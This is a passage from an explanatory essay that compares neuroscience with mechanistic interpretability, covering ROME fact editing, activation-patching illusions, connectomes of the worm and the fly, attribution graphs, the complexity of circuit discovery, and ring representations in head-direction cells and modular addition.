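The Space Needle is now in Paris and the other landmark is still in Seattle. But a third landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the Space Needle's, would now give 0.8 for Seattle and 0.6 for Paris. The full formula reduces this kind of interference:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

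Here $k_*$ is the subject's key and $v_*$ is the new value. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among other keys, so that the change can mostly avoid them. They compute $k_*$ by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. To find $v_*$, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" but has little effect on how it continues "Space Needle is a".

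The search selects whatever makes the model output "Paris", so success on the original prompt is weak evidence. Reworded prompts and prompts about similar subjects are better tests. Across 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original answer on 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training on the new fact scored 87.9% and 40.4% on the same two tests.

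After a language model was edited to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. The edit didn't change the field the model gave for the physicist Robert Millikan. But such edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so that answer needs a separate edit.

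Experimenters have also inserted a false memory into mice. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, labelled dentate cells that were active in one box, then stimulated them while the mice received shocks in another. The mice later froze in the first box, where they had never received a shock. Like ROME, the experiment attached something new to an existing representation, which was of a box in the mice and of a building in the language model. According to the 2026 review, the procedure worked in the dentate gyrus but not in CA1.

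### Tracing and editing disagree

On average across many facts, ROME's edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found its new effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether the match held for individual facts. If it did, and tracing pointed to layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another, an edit at layer 5 should work better on the first fact than on the second.

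"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew. ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero in most other layers.

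| What predicts the success of a ROME edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested. Scores varied little among those other layers, so there wasn't much for tracing to explain. But they got the same result when they scored edits on rewordings and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

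They conclude that tracing finds where information about a fact passes while the model computes its answer, whereas editing finds where a change can alter that answer. Neither directly establishes which weights store the fact.

The three can easily differ. Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 4 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 14 add 10 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the weights that supplied "Seattle" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that something like this happens, and that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. This is a little puzzling, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where a fact enters.

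Tracing still helped identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit, and researchers kept using the method. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests ROME and three later editing methods on a two-layer toy model, and uses tracing to choose which layer to edit. That seems a reasonable way to find a layer where edits work on average, but a successful edit is not good evidence that the fact was stored there.

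### Patching through an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers an explanation of how an edit can work even when it is made in the wrong place. The explanation concerns patching along a single direction in a layer's activations, rather than copying the whole activation.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so only unit 3 seems to carry the signal.

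Now run the network on 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying units 1 and 2 in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. But suppose the experimenter patches only along the direction halfway between those two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$:

$$h + \big(v^{\mathsf T}h' - v^{\mathsf T}h\big)\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1)$$

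The output is now $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if the input were 5. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from unit 1 and uses it to switch on unit 2. An experimenter who saw only the output might well conclude that the network represents its input along this direction.

Feed-forward layers have plenty of room for this. Those in GPT-2 Small have 3,072 units but output only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in a layer's activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the names in the Mary-and-John task. They searched in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found contributes almost nothing to this task.

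| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

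A negative figure means the model became more confident in the right name. When they remove the part of the direction that can't influence the output, most of the effect in the feed-forward layer disappears, as it would in the three-unit network, but the effect in the residual stream hardly changes. They even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones.

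They found the same thing with facts. A patch along one direction could make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but patching the whole layer's activation had almost no effect. They showed that, over a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as a change along one such direction. ROME could therefore succeed by opening a new pathway through a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found editing success unrelated to tracing results.

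Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-unit network illustrates the first objection. The activation along $v$ is $x/\sqrt2$, and the output weights along $v$ are $\sqrt2$, so this direction contributes $x$ to the output. Unit 3 also contributes $x$, and a third direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$, contributes $-x$. Either $v$ or unit 3 could therefore be carrying the signal, with the third direction cancelling the other's contribution. Makelov and colleagues accept this about the toy network but argue that doing the same in a real model would mean mixing activations from different components,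 such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop alignment search and co-wrote the reply, is also an author on the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which suggests that the two sides did not disagree much.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) returns to the dispute and adds two complications. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so a larger effect isn't enough to identify an illusion. And a patch can open an unused pathway without making an unusually large change to the activations. In the three-unit example, the patch changes the activations by (2, 2, 0), half the size of the natural difference between the two runs, (4, 0, 4), so a check only for abnormally large activations would miss it.

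The Transmitter's essay uses such results to question neuroscientists' similar tendency to assume that cells are responsible for a behaviour if stimulating them produces it. Stimulating cells with light might make a mouse freeze through a pathway that natural recall doesn't use. But Roy and colleagues found that after they stimulated labelled cells in CA1 or the amygdala, the pattern of activity across about 15 other regions correlated with the pattern in natural recall, although fewer regions were active. This suggests that the light sets off at least part of the natural recall process.

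### Memories that are kept but not recalled

An animal can also keep a memory that it no longer recalls. Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labelled dentate cells in 17-day-old mice as they learned to fear a box. At 63 days old, the mice froze when light activated those cells, but mice that had received no shocks in infancy didn't. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* reports that light also restored a weak memory of where objects had been, which mice normally forgot within a day.

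Something about the experience must have lasted in these animals, even though ordinary cues no longer reached it. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their index would miss such cells, because it is based on which regions natural recall activates. The experiments still don't show that the trace lies inside the labelled cells, because it could just as well lie in their connections to cells elsewhere, and a connection between two regions doesn't belong to either one. In the object-memory experiment, the light fell on the fibres running from one part of the hippocampus to another.

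A language model's facts must be stored somewhere in its weights, because nothing else remains between one prompt and the next. But a fact may survive an edit that seems to replace it. If an edit fully replaced the Space Needle's location with Paris, the model's answers should also reflect that visitors need euros and that Seattle has lost a landmark. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which editing a fact often failed to change others that follow from it. We would expect such failures if an edit overrides an answer at one point in the network and leaves much of the old knowledge in place.

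## Complete wiring diagrams: worm, fly and network weights

If a memory can lie in the connections between brain regions, a complete map of those connections should help to find it. Every trained network comes with such a map. Biologists have had one for a whole animal, a worm, since 1986, and their experience suggests how useful a map is without other measurements. The microchip's wiring was enough to run the chip in simulation, though it didn't explain what the chip was doing. The worm's wiring has so far not been enough to simulate the worm.

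### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which researchers can identify from one worm to the next. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after years of tracing neurons through electron-microscope images of thin slices. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that a major gap remained among the neurons of the ventral cord, and that earlier attempts to complete the diagram had assumed, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of others. The paper says that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

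Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this by measuring where signals go. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and carry a fluorescent marker of activity. They excited one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), exciting the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

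Because a signal can pass through several neurons, the researchers simulated the whole network rather than only checking whether each responding pair shared a synapse. They took connection strengths from the wiring diagram and estimated signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But over all pairs the fit had a negative $R^2$, so the predictions did worse than giving every pair the average response. Many directly wired pairs also showed no functional connection.

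Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring was right and only the strengths and signs of the connections were wrong. They fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, without allowing any connection that the diagram lacks. The fit improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals don't travel along the wiring. Neurons can release molecules such as peptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet exciting it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, judging by the wiring, should have stayed quiet. The responses were weak or absent in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons in the head that had a functional connection in normal worms and reliably had none in the mutants. These signals were about as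 fast as the others, so peptides do more than slowly adjust a worm's general state.

Peptides are only part of the explanation, because the mutants' signals also fitted the anatomy poorly. The engineered worms were sluggish, and the researchers immobilised them for the recordings, so signals may travel differently in a healthy, moving worm. Even so, the measured map predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than any of the anatomical models did.

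### The fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps a much larger brain, from one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons in the images, and people corrected the tracing, which took an estimated 33 person-years.

A map like this is very useful for generating hypotheses. Dorkenwald and colleagues followed the wiring from the three small extra eyes on top of a fly's head to the neurons that send commands to its body. They found that cells along the way receive inhibition from the eye on their own side and excitation from the one on the opposite side, and they infer that the fly rolls to turn these eyes towards the light. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) similarly predicted from wiring that six cell types belong to a circuit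 for seeing shapes. Both predictions need to be tested with recordings.

Simulating the brain requires additional assumptions. According to Dorkenwald and colleagues, existing simulations assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, and infer its sign from the transmitter that the neuron probably releases. They cite evidence that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, so synapse counts may be a poor guide to strength. The review *Connectomes* adds that mistakes in identifying transmitters carry over into the simulated activity.

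### Adding a task to the wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) got much further by combining the wiring diagram with a training task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, they built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types that process motion. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 unknown parameters, because all cells of one type share the same properties. They set these parameters by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

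The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did the task best with results from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types whose preference was already known, the typical prediction across the ten was right about whether the cell responds more to brightening or dimming light. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells.

Accurate predictions required both detailed wiring and training. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network got the light and dark preferences mostly right but predicted the direction of motion poorly. A trained network given only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. The abstract slightly understates the biological data used by describing wiring as the only measurement, since the signs of the connections came from separate data on transmitters and receptors.

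Wiring alone leaves much of what a circuit does undetermined. For example, neurons A and B might both connect to C, which fires when its weighted input passes a threshold.

| Strength from A | Strength from B | Threshold of C | C fires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | A and B both fire |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | either fires |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | A fires without B |

The wiring diagram is the same in all three rows. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem in larger networks. They used one network to stand in for the brain and trained a second, with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, to reproduce the first one's activity. They found that wiring alone often does not determine the activity of a network that performs a given task.

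They also found that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the second network's activity match the first's, according to the abstract for their van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024). In the example above, a researcher could tell the three rows apart by recording C while exciting A alone and then B alone.

The success in the fly is consistent with this. The fly's visual system repeats the same circuit hundreds of times, so few numbers were unknown, and Lappalainen and colleagues say that their approach is more likely to work when connections are sparse. Even in the fly, the 50 versions of the model ended up with different values for the unknown numbers, though the best ones mostly agreed about what each cell responds to.

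| | Worm or fly | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts connect | measured | known |
| Strength of each connection | estimated from synapses | known |
| Sign of each connection | inferred from transmitters or genes | known |
| Signals outside the wiring | mostly missing | none |
| How each part turns input into output | assumed | known |
| Task of the whole system | guessed from behaviour | known for training |
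| Role of each part in the task | unknown | unknown |

### When the strengths are known

A network's weight file contains most of the information the biologists lacked, but the last row of the table is still empty. One reason is that a connection's effect depends on the other connections along the same route. Suppose an input reaches an output by two routes, each through a different unit. The weights on the first route are 0.5 and 2, so it contributes 1. The weights on the second are 1 and −1, so it contributes −1. The contributions cancel, so the input has no overall effect even though none of the four weights is zero.

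Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, added up all the routes in small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over several time steps. They chose tasks for which they could work out the ideal relation between inputs and outputs. In the simplest, the network had to average its inputs within separate groups. The recurrent weights correlated only weakly with the ideal relation (0.24), but the sum over routes of two to six steps correlated with it almost perfectly (0.99). On a task that required multiplication, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.92.

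The low figures are weaker evidence than they look because hidden units have no natural order. Even if the network kept the groups perfectly separate inside, one would not expect a table of its hidden units' weights to resemble a table of inputs and outputs. The high figures are more useful because they suggest that a researcher can recover what such a network does from its weights by following whole routes.

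This is much harder in a transformer, because the amount of information an attention head moves between positions depends on the text. Researchers therefore usually trace circuits by running the model on particular prompts.

### The indirect-object circuit

The classic example is a circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" as the last word of a sentence that has named Mary once and John twice. The circuit involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry out roughly three steps.

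1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has already appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They found the heads by working backwards from the answer, patching activations along one route at a time. To test the result, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. The full model scored "Mary" 3.56 higher than "John" on average, making "Mary" roughly 35 times as likely, and the circuit alone kept 87% of that difference. But removing the main name movers lowered the difference by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. This was an early example of the compensation that later ablation studies measured.

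The circuit was a landmark because it gave a step-by-step account of something a real language model does. But it took a great deal of manual work to explain one kind of sentence, which the researchers generated from templates. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) called such manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models. Their algorithm, ACDC, also works backwards from the output, keeping only the connections whose removal changes the result by more than a chosen amount. On a task that involves comparing years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 connections, and people had already found all 68 by hand.

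A list of heads and connections still doesn't say what passes along them. In the Mary-and-John circuit, people worked that out head by head.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces a model's computation through a replacement model, which has interpretable features in place of the feed-forward units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explained the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

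The replacement uses transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what a feed-forward layer does, taking the same input and producing the same output by way of a few active features. In Anthropic's version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. If $\mathbf f^{k}$ is the list of feature activities at layer $k$, the imitation of the feed-forward output at layer $\ell$ is

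$$\hat{\mathbf y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf f^{\,k}$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat{\mathbf y}^{\,\ell}$ and the real output, and penalizes activity. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a feature for Michael Jordan in one layer and a feature for sport in another combine into a feature for talk about basketball.

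Errors build up when the imitations run one after another. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half the prompts. The researchers therefore adapt the replacement to each prompt by adding the correction each layer needs to match the original exactly, and by freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original run. With those fixed, one feature's contribution to another's input is its activity multiplied by the sum of the weights along the routes between them. For example, a feature with an activity of 3 and weights that add up to 0.5 contributes 1.5. The attribution graph shows these contributions, from the prompt's tokens to the answer, after the researchers have pruned the weak ones and grouped similar features by hand.

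In the best-known example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a simple association.

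The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it on Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from another prompt. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step, since general damage to the model wouldn't make it name California's capital.

Another graph is relevant to researchers' failure to find a carried 1 in Llama. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. Llama may well add differently, but the result shows that a language model can be good at sums without using the schoolbook method.

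These examples are successful cases, and the researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they said, a graph captured only part of the mechanism. The quarter is their own judgement of how often the method helped, and it doesn't measure how much of the model they understood.

Frozen attention is probably the most serious gap. In the Mary-and-John circuit, an important step is that some heads change where the name movers attend. An attribution graph treats those attention patterns as fixed, so it could show "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence without explaining why "John" didn't. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). A head's attention score depends on the product of a vector at one position and a vector at another, so they split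 the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

The correction at each layer is also a problem, because it carries part of the computation but has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that ordinary units give equally sparse circuits. This suggests a way to avoid the correction, since using the model's own units requires no substitute that imitates them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) lists graphs of single prompts in commercial models among the established methods of circuit discovery.

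### The number of possible circuits

All these methods take shortcuts, because nobody can test every possible circuit. As with the sets of units that one could silence, $n$ parts give $2^n$ candidates. For 100 parts,

$$2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$$

At a billion tests a second, the search would take about 40 trillion years. Looking only for small circuits helps, but less so as the circuits get larger. A set of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten.

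Removing parts one at a time takes only 100 tests, but can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a behaviour works with part A alone, or with B and C together. If the experimenter happens to try removing A first, the behaviour survives and A is gone for good. The search ends with B and C, since neither can now go, and never reports that A was enough. (Both circuits are real, so an experimenter who finds one shouldn't assume there are no others.)

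A problem with many candidate solutions can still be easy to solve. Software finds the shortest route between two towns almost instantly, although the number of possible routes is vast. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) therefore asked, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, whether a clever method could find circuits without checking every candidate. They proved that many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that is enough to produce an output, have no method that is both fast and always right, assuming the standard conjecture in computer science that P is not equal to NP. Many of these problems stay hard even when the network or the circuit is limited in various ways, or when an approximate answer would do.

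The proofs cover only the worst case for networks made entirely of feed-forward layers. They show that no fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every such network, but they leave open whether training ever produces the networks where fast methods fail. Trained models might have enough structure to make their circuits easy to find, and the good scores of fast methods in the 2025 benchmark suggest that some do.

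Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest questions that can be answered quickly. One is how to find a working circuit with at least one part it can't do without. A circuit with no parts fails and one with all 100 works, so if parts are added one at a time, in any order, some addition must turn failure into success. Testing the halfway point, and then the middle of whichever half runs from failure to success, finds such an addition in at most seven tests. The resulting circuit may contain many useless parts, but it fails without the last one added.

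### Wiring compared with rewired copies

Once researchers have a graph, they can study its overall shape, such as whether it has hubs or clusters. Network neuroscience has done this for brains for about two decades. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should adopt its tools, especially its practice of comparing every pattern with a null model.

For example, suppose a graph has 1,000 connections, and a group of important heads sends 200 of them while a group in later layers receives 200. If we shuffled the connections but kept each head's incoming and outgoing totals, about 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 would run between the two groups by chance. Finding 40 in the real model would therefore not be evidence of a special pathway. In a transformer, the shuffle must also respect the order of the layers. Otherwise the random copies will contain connections from later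 layers to earlier ones, and any real model will look unusual by comparison.

*A Path Already Walked* asks researchers to state what counts as a part, how they turned effects into connections, which prompts and null model they used, and what behaviour the graph should predict. It proposes eight tests, each with a result that would count as failure. It reports no experiments, so it is still unknown whether any of these patterns helps to explain a transformer.

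Short paths between a fly's neurons don't guarantee that signals spread easily through its whole brain, because signals can fade along the way. Graph analyses find short paths between almost any two neurons. But when *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) modelled activity on the wiring, it found small, independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group had little effect on the rest.

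Choosing the null model is also harder than it sounds. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) uses the fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues to test whether a network with the fly's real wiring learns faster than one with random wiring. The table shows how far the random version exceeded the fly version after five training steps, so a positive number favours the fly.

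| Starting values | Random wiring | Extra error | Extra activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| from a model trained on fly wiring | same number of connections | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| same random start for both | same number of connections | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| same random start for both | each neuron keeps its number of connections | 0.000 | −0.011 |

The fly's large advantage in the first row comes mostly from the starting values, which had already adapted to its wiring. The advantage disappears when the starting values don't favor that wiring. Tests of sparse autoencoders on random-weight transformers similarly showed the need for a fair comparison.

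However, the experiment can't show that the fly's wiring makes no difference to learning. Both versions were trained for only five or ten steps and had probably learned almost nothing. They scored about 0.52, and if the error is an average over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a model that always output zero would score 0.5. The strictest random wiring was also still mostly the fly's. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each of which changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the 1.5 million connections stayed where they were. The result also doesn't bear on Lappalainen and colleagues' main claim, which was about predicting the activity of real neurons.

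Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated animals that search for food by smell. Some had a compressed version of the fly's wiring and others had rewired copies of it, and he let each kind evolve for 600 generations. The rewired animals were doing better by the end, but there was no detectable difference when performance was averaged over the whole run, which was his preregistered main measure.

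The rewired animals had a shortcut from smell neurons to the neurons that command movement. In the fly's own wiring, only 0.012% of the output from smell neurons takes this direct route. Standard shuffling raised this to more than 10%, even when every neuron kept its number of connections. When Park shuffled only the interior and left the sensory and motor connections alone, the difference in final performance nearly disappeared. Adding the shortcut to the fly's own wiring improved performance in all ten repetitions, whereas rewiring the same kinds of connection without creating shortcuts had almost no effect.

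The shuffling preserved everything it was meant to, but it also created a direct route from smell to movement that determined the result of the comparison. That route is useful in Park's simulated world and might not help a real fly. Shuffling an attribution graph could create a similar shortcut from the words of a prompt to the answer, so researchers would need to check the length of the routes as well as the number of connections.

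## Functions carried by a whole population: the head-direction ring and modular addition

Studies of wiring start from parts and connections, but an animal's sense of direction is easier to describe from what many cells do together. Mice, rats and other mammals have head-direction cells, each of which fires fastest when the head points in a certain direction, wherever the animal is.

Suppose four such cells prefer north, east, south and west, and each fires at 10 + 10 cos(*d*) spikes a second, where *d* is the angle between the animal's heading and the cell's preferred direction. When the animal faces 30° east of north, the rates are 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5. No cell prefers that heading, but the four rates together determine it. North minus south is 17.3, east minus west is 10, and 10/17.3 is the tangent of 30°.

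The four rates can also be treated as coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. As the animal turns full circle, the point moves around a closed loop, and most other combinations of rates never occur. Each heading corresponds to a position on the loop, and one cell's rate alone is not enough to determine that position.

Animals keep track of their heading in the dark too, so something must hold the activity in place without visual input. Theorists proposed a ring attractor, in which the cells form a conceptual ring ordered by preferred direction. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest, so a patch of activity, or bump, sustains itself. Because the connections are the same all the way round, the bump is equally stable at any position and can store any direction.

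### The fly's compass

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, found such a bump in fruit flies. They imaged neurons in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, while a fly with its head held still walked on a ball in a virtual-reality arena. The ellipsoid body divides into 16 wedges, and the bump covered about five or six of them, according to the review *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*. The bump followed landmarks when the fly could see them. In darkness it moved as the fly turned, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

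A persistent bump might be sustained by the ring itself or by direction signals from another area. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by using light to create an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump faded and the circuit maintained the new one. The ring therefore can't represent north and southwest at once, as the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) explains. Excitation between neighbours and inhibition of everything else should produce this behaviour.

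Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found neurons that move the bump. These neurons respond to a combination of heading and turning speed, so their mixed selectivity has a clear use. They form two mirror-image sets, one for clockwise turns and one for anticlockwise turns, and their connections to the compass neurons push the bump round. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) adds that the compass needs such neurons to track heading in the dark, and that stimulating them shifts the bump predictably.

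### The mouse's ring

In the fly, neurons for neighbouring directions lie next to each other, so the ring is visible under a microscope. Mammals lack this layout, and in 2017, according to the Simons Foundation, nobody had definitive evidence of where a rat's ring attractor might be.

In *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit across waking and sleep*, Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019) looked for the ring in joint activity instead. They took recordings of head-direction cells in mice and treated the firing rates at each moment as a point, as in the four-cell example. They gave the analysis no information about which way the mouse was facing. A method from topology, which detects holes in a cloud of points, revealed a single loop. They fitted a curve to the loop, and once they had chosen a starting point and direction, distance along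 the curve closely matched the mouse's heading.

The same ring appeared in REM sleep, when the activity no longer depended on where the mouse's head was pointing, so the ring wasn't just a copy of what the mouse was seeing or doing. In non-REM sleep the activity often left the ring. The analysis doesn't show which cells generate the ring, since the recorded cells might receive it from another area. But the ring still correctly describes how these cells behave together, and the researchers found it without a wiring diagram.

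### Adding on a clock

Numbers can also be arranged on a ring, like the hours on a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. This is addition modulo 12, and it can be done by adding angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° corresponds to 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned to add in roughly this way. It had one layer with 512 feed-forward units, and its numbers started again at 113 instead of 12. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, giving it only the numbers and the answers. The trained network represented each number by the cosine and sine of an angle. With $w$ as the angle for one step, the angles for $a$ and $b$ can be added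 with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For 9 and 5 on the clock, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is right. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. A second ring, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, helps to separate them. It also gives 2 a score of 1, but gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. When the two rings' scores are added, 2 gets a total of 2, while the best wrong answers, 4 and 12, get 1. With 113 numbers, the answers next to the right one on a single ring would score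 0.998, and the network used five rings at once.

### How the researchers tested the account

Regular waves in the weights and activations were the first clue that the network computes with waves, but it might contain them without using them. Under Nanda and colleagues' account, the final scores should depend on ten directions in the feed-forward layer, a cosine and a sine for each ring. The predicted functions of $a+b$ explained 93–98% of the variance in activity along these directions.

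They then removed everything except those ten directions, and the network's loss (its error on the task) fell by half. This is a strong result because removing what the account treats as irrelevant helped. When they instead removed the ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

Individual units were interpretable too. Nanda and colleagues could approximate 433 of the 512 units with a simple formula involving a single ring. Replacing those units' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. But each unit, like a head-direction cell, is ambiguous on its own. It takes the same value for many different sums, so only the group identifies the answer.

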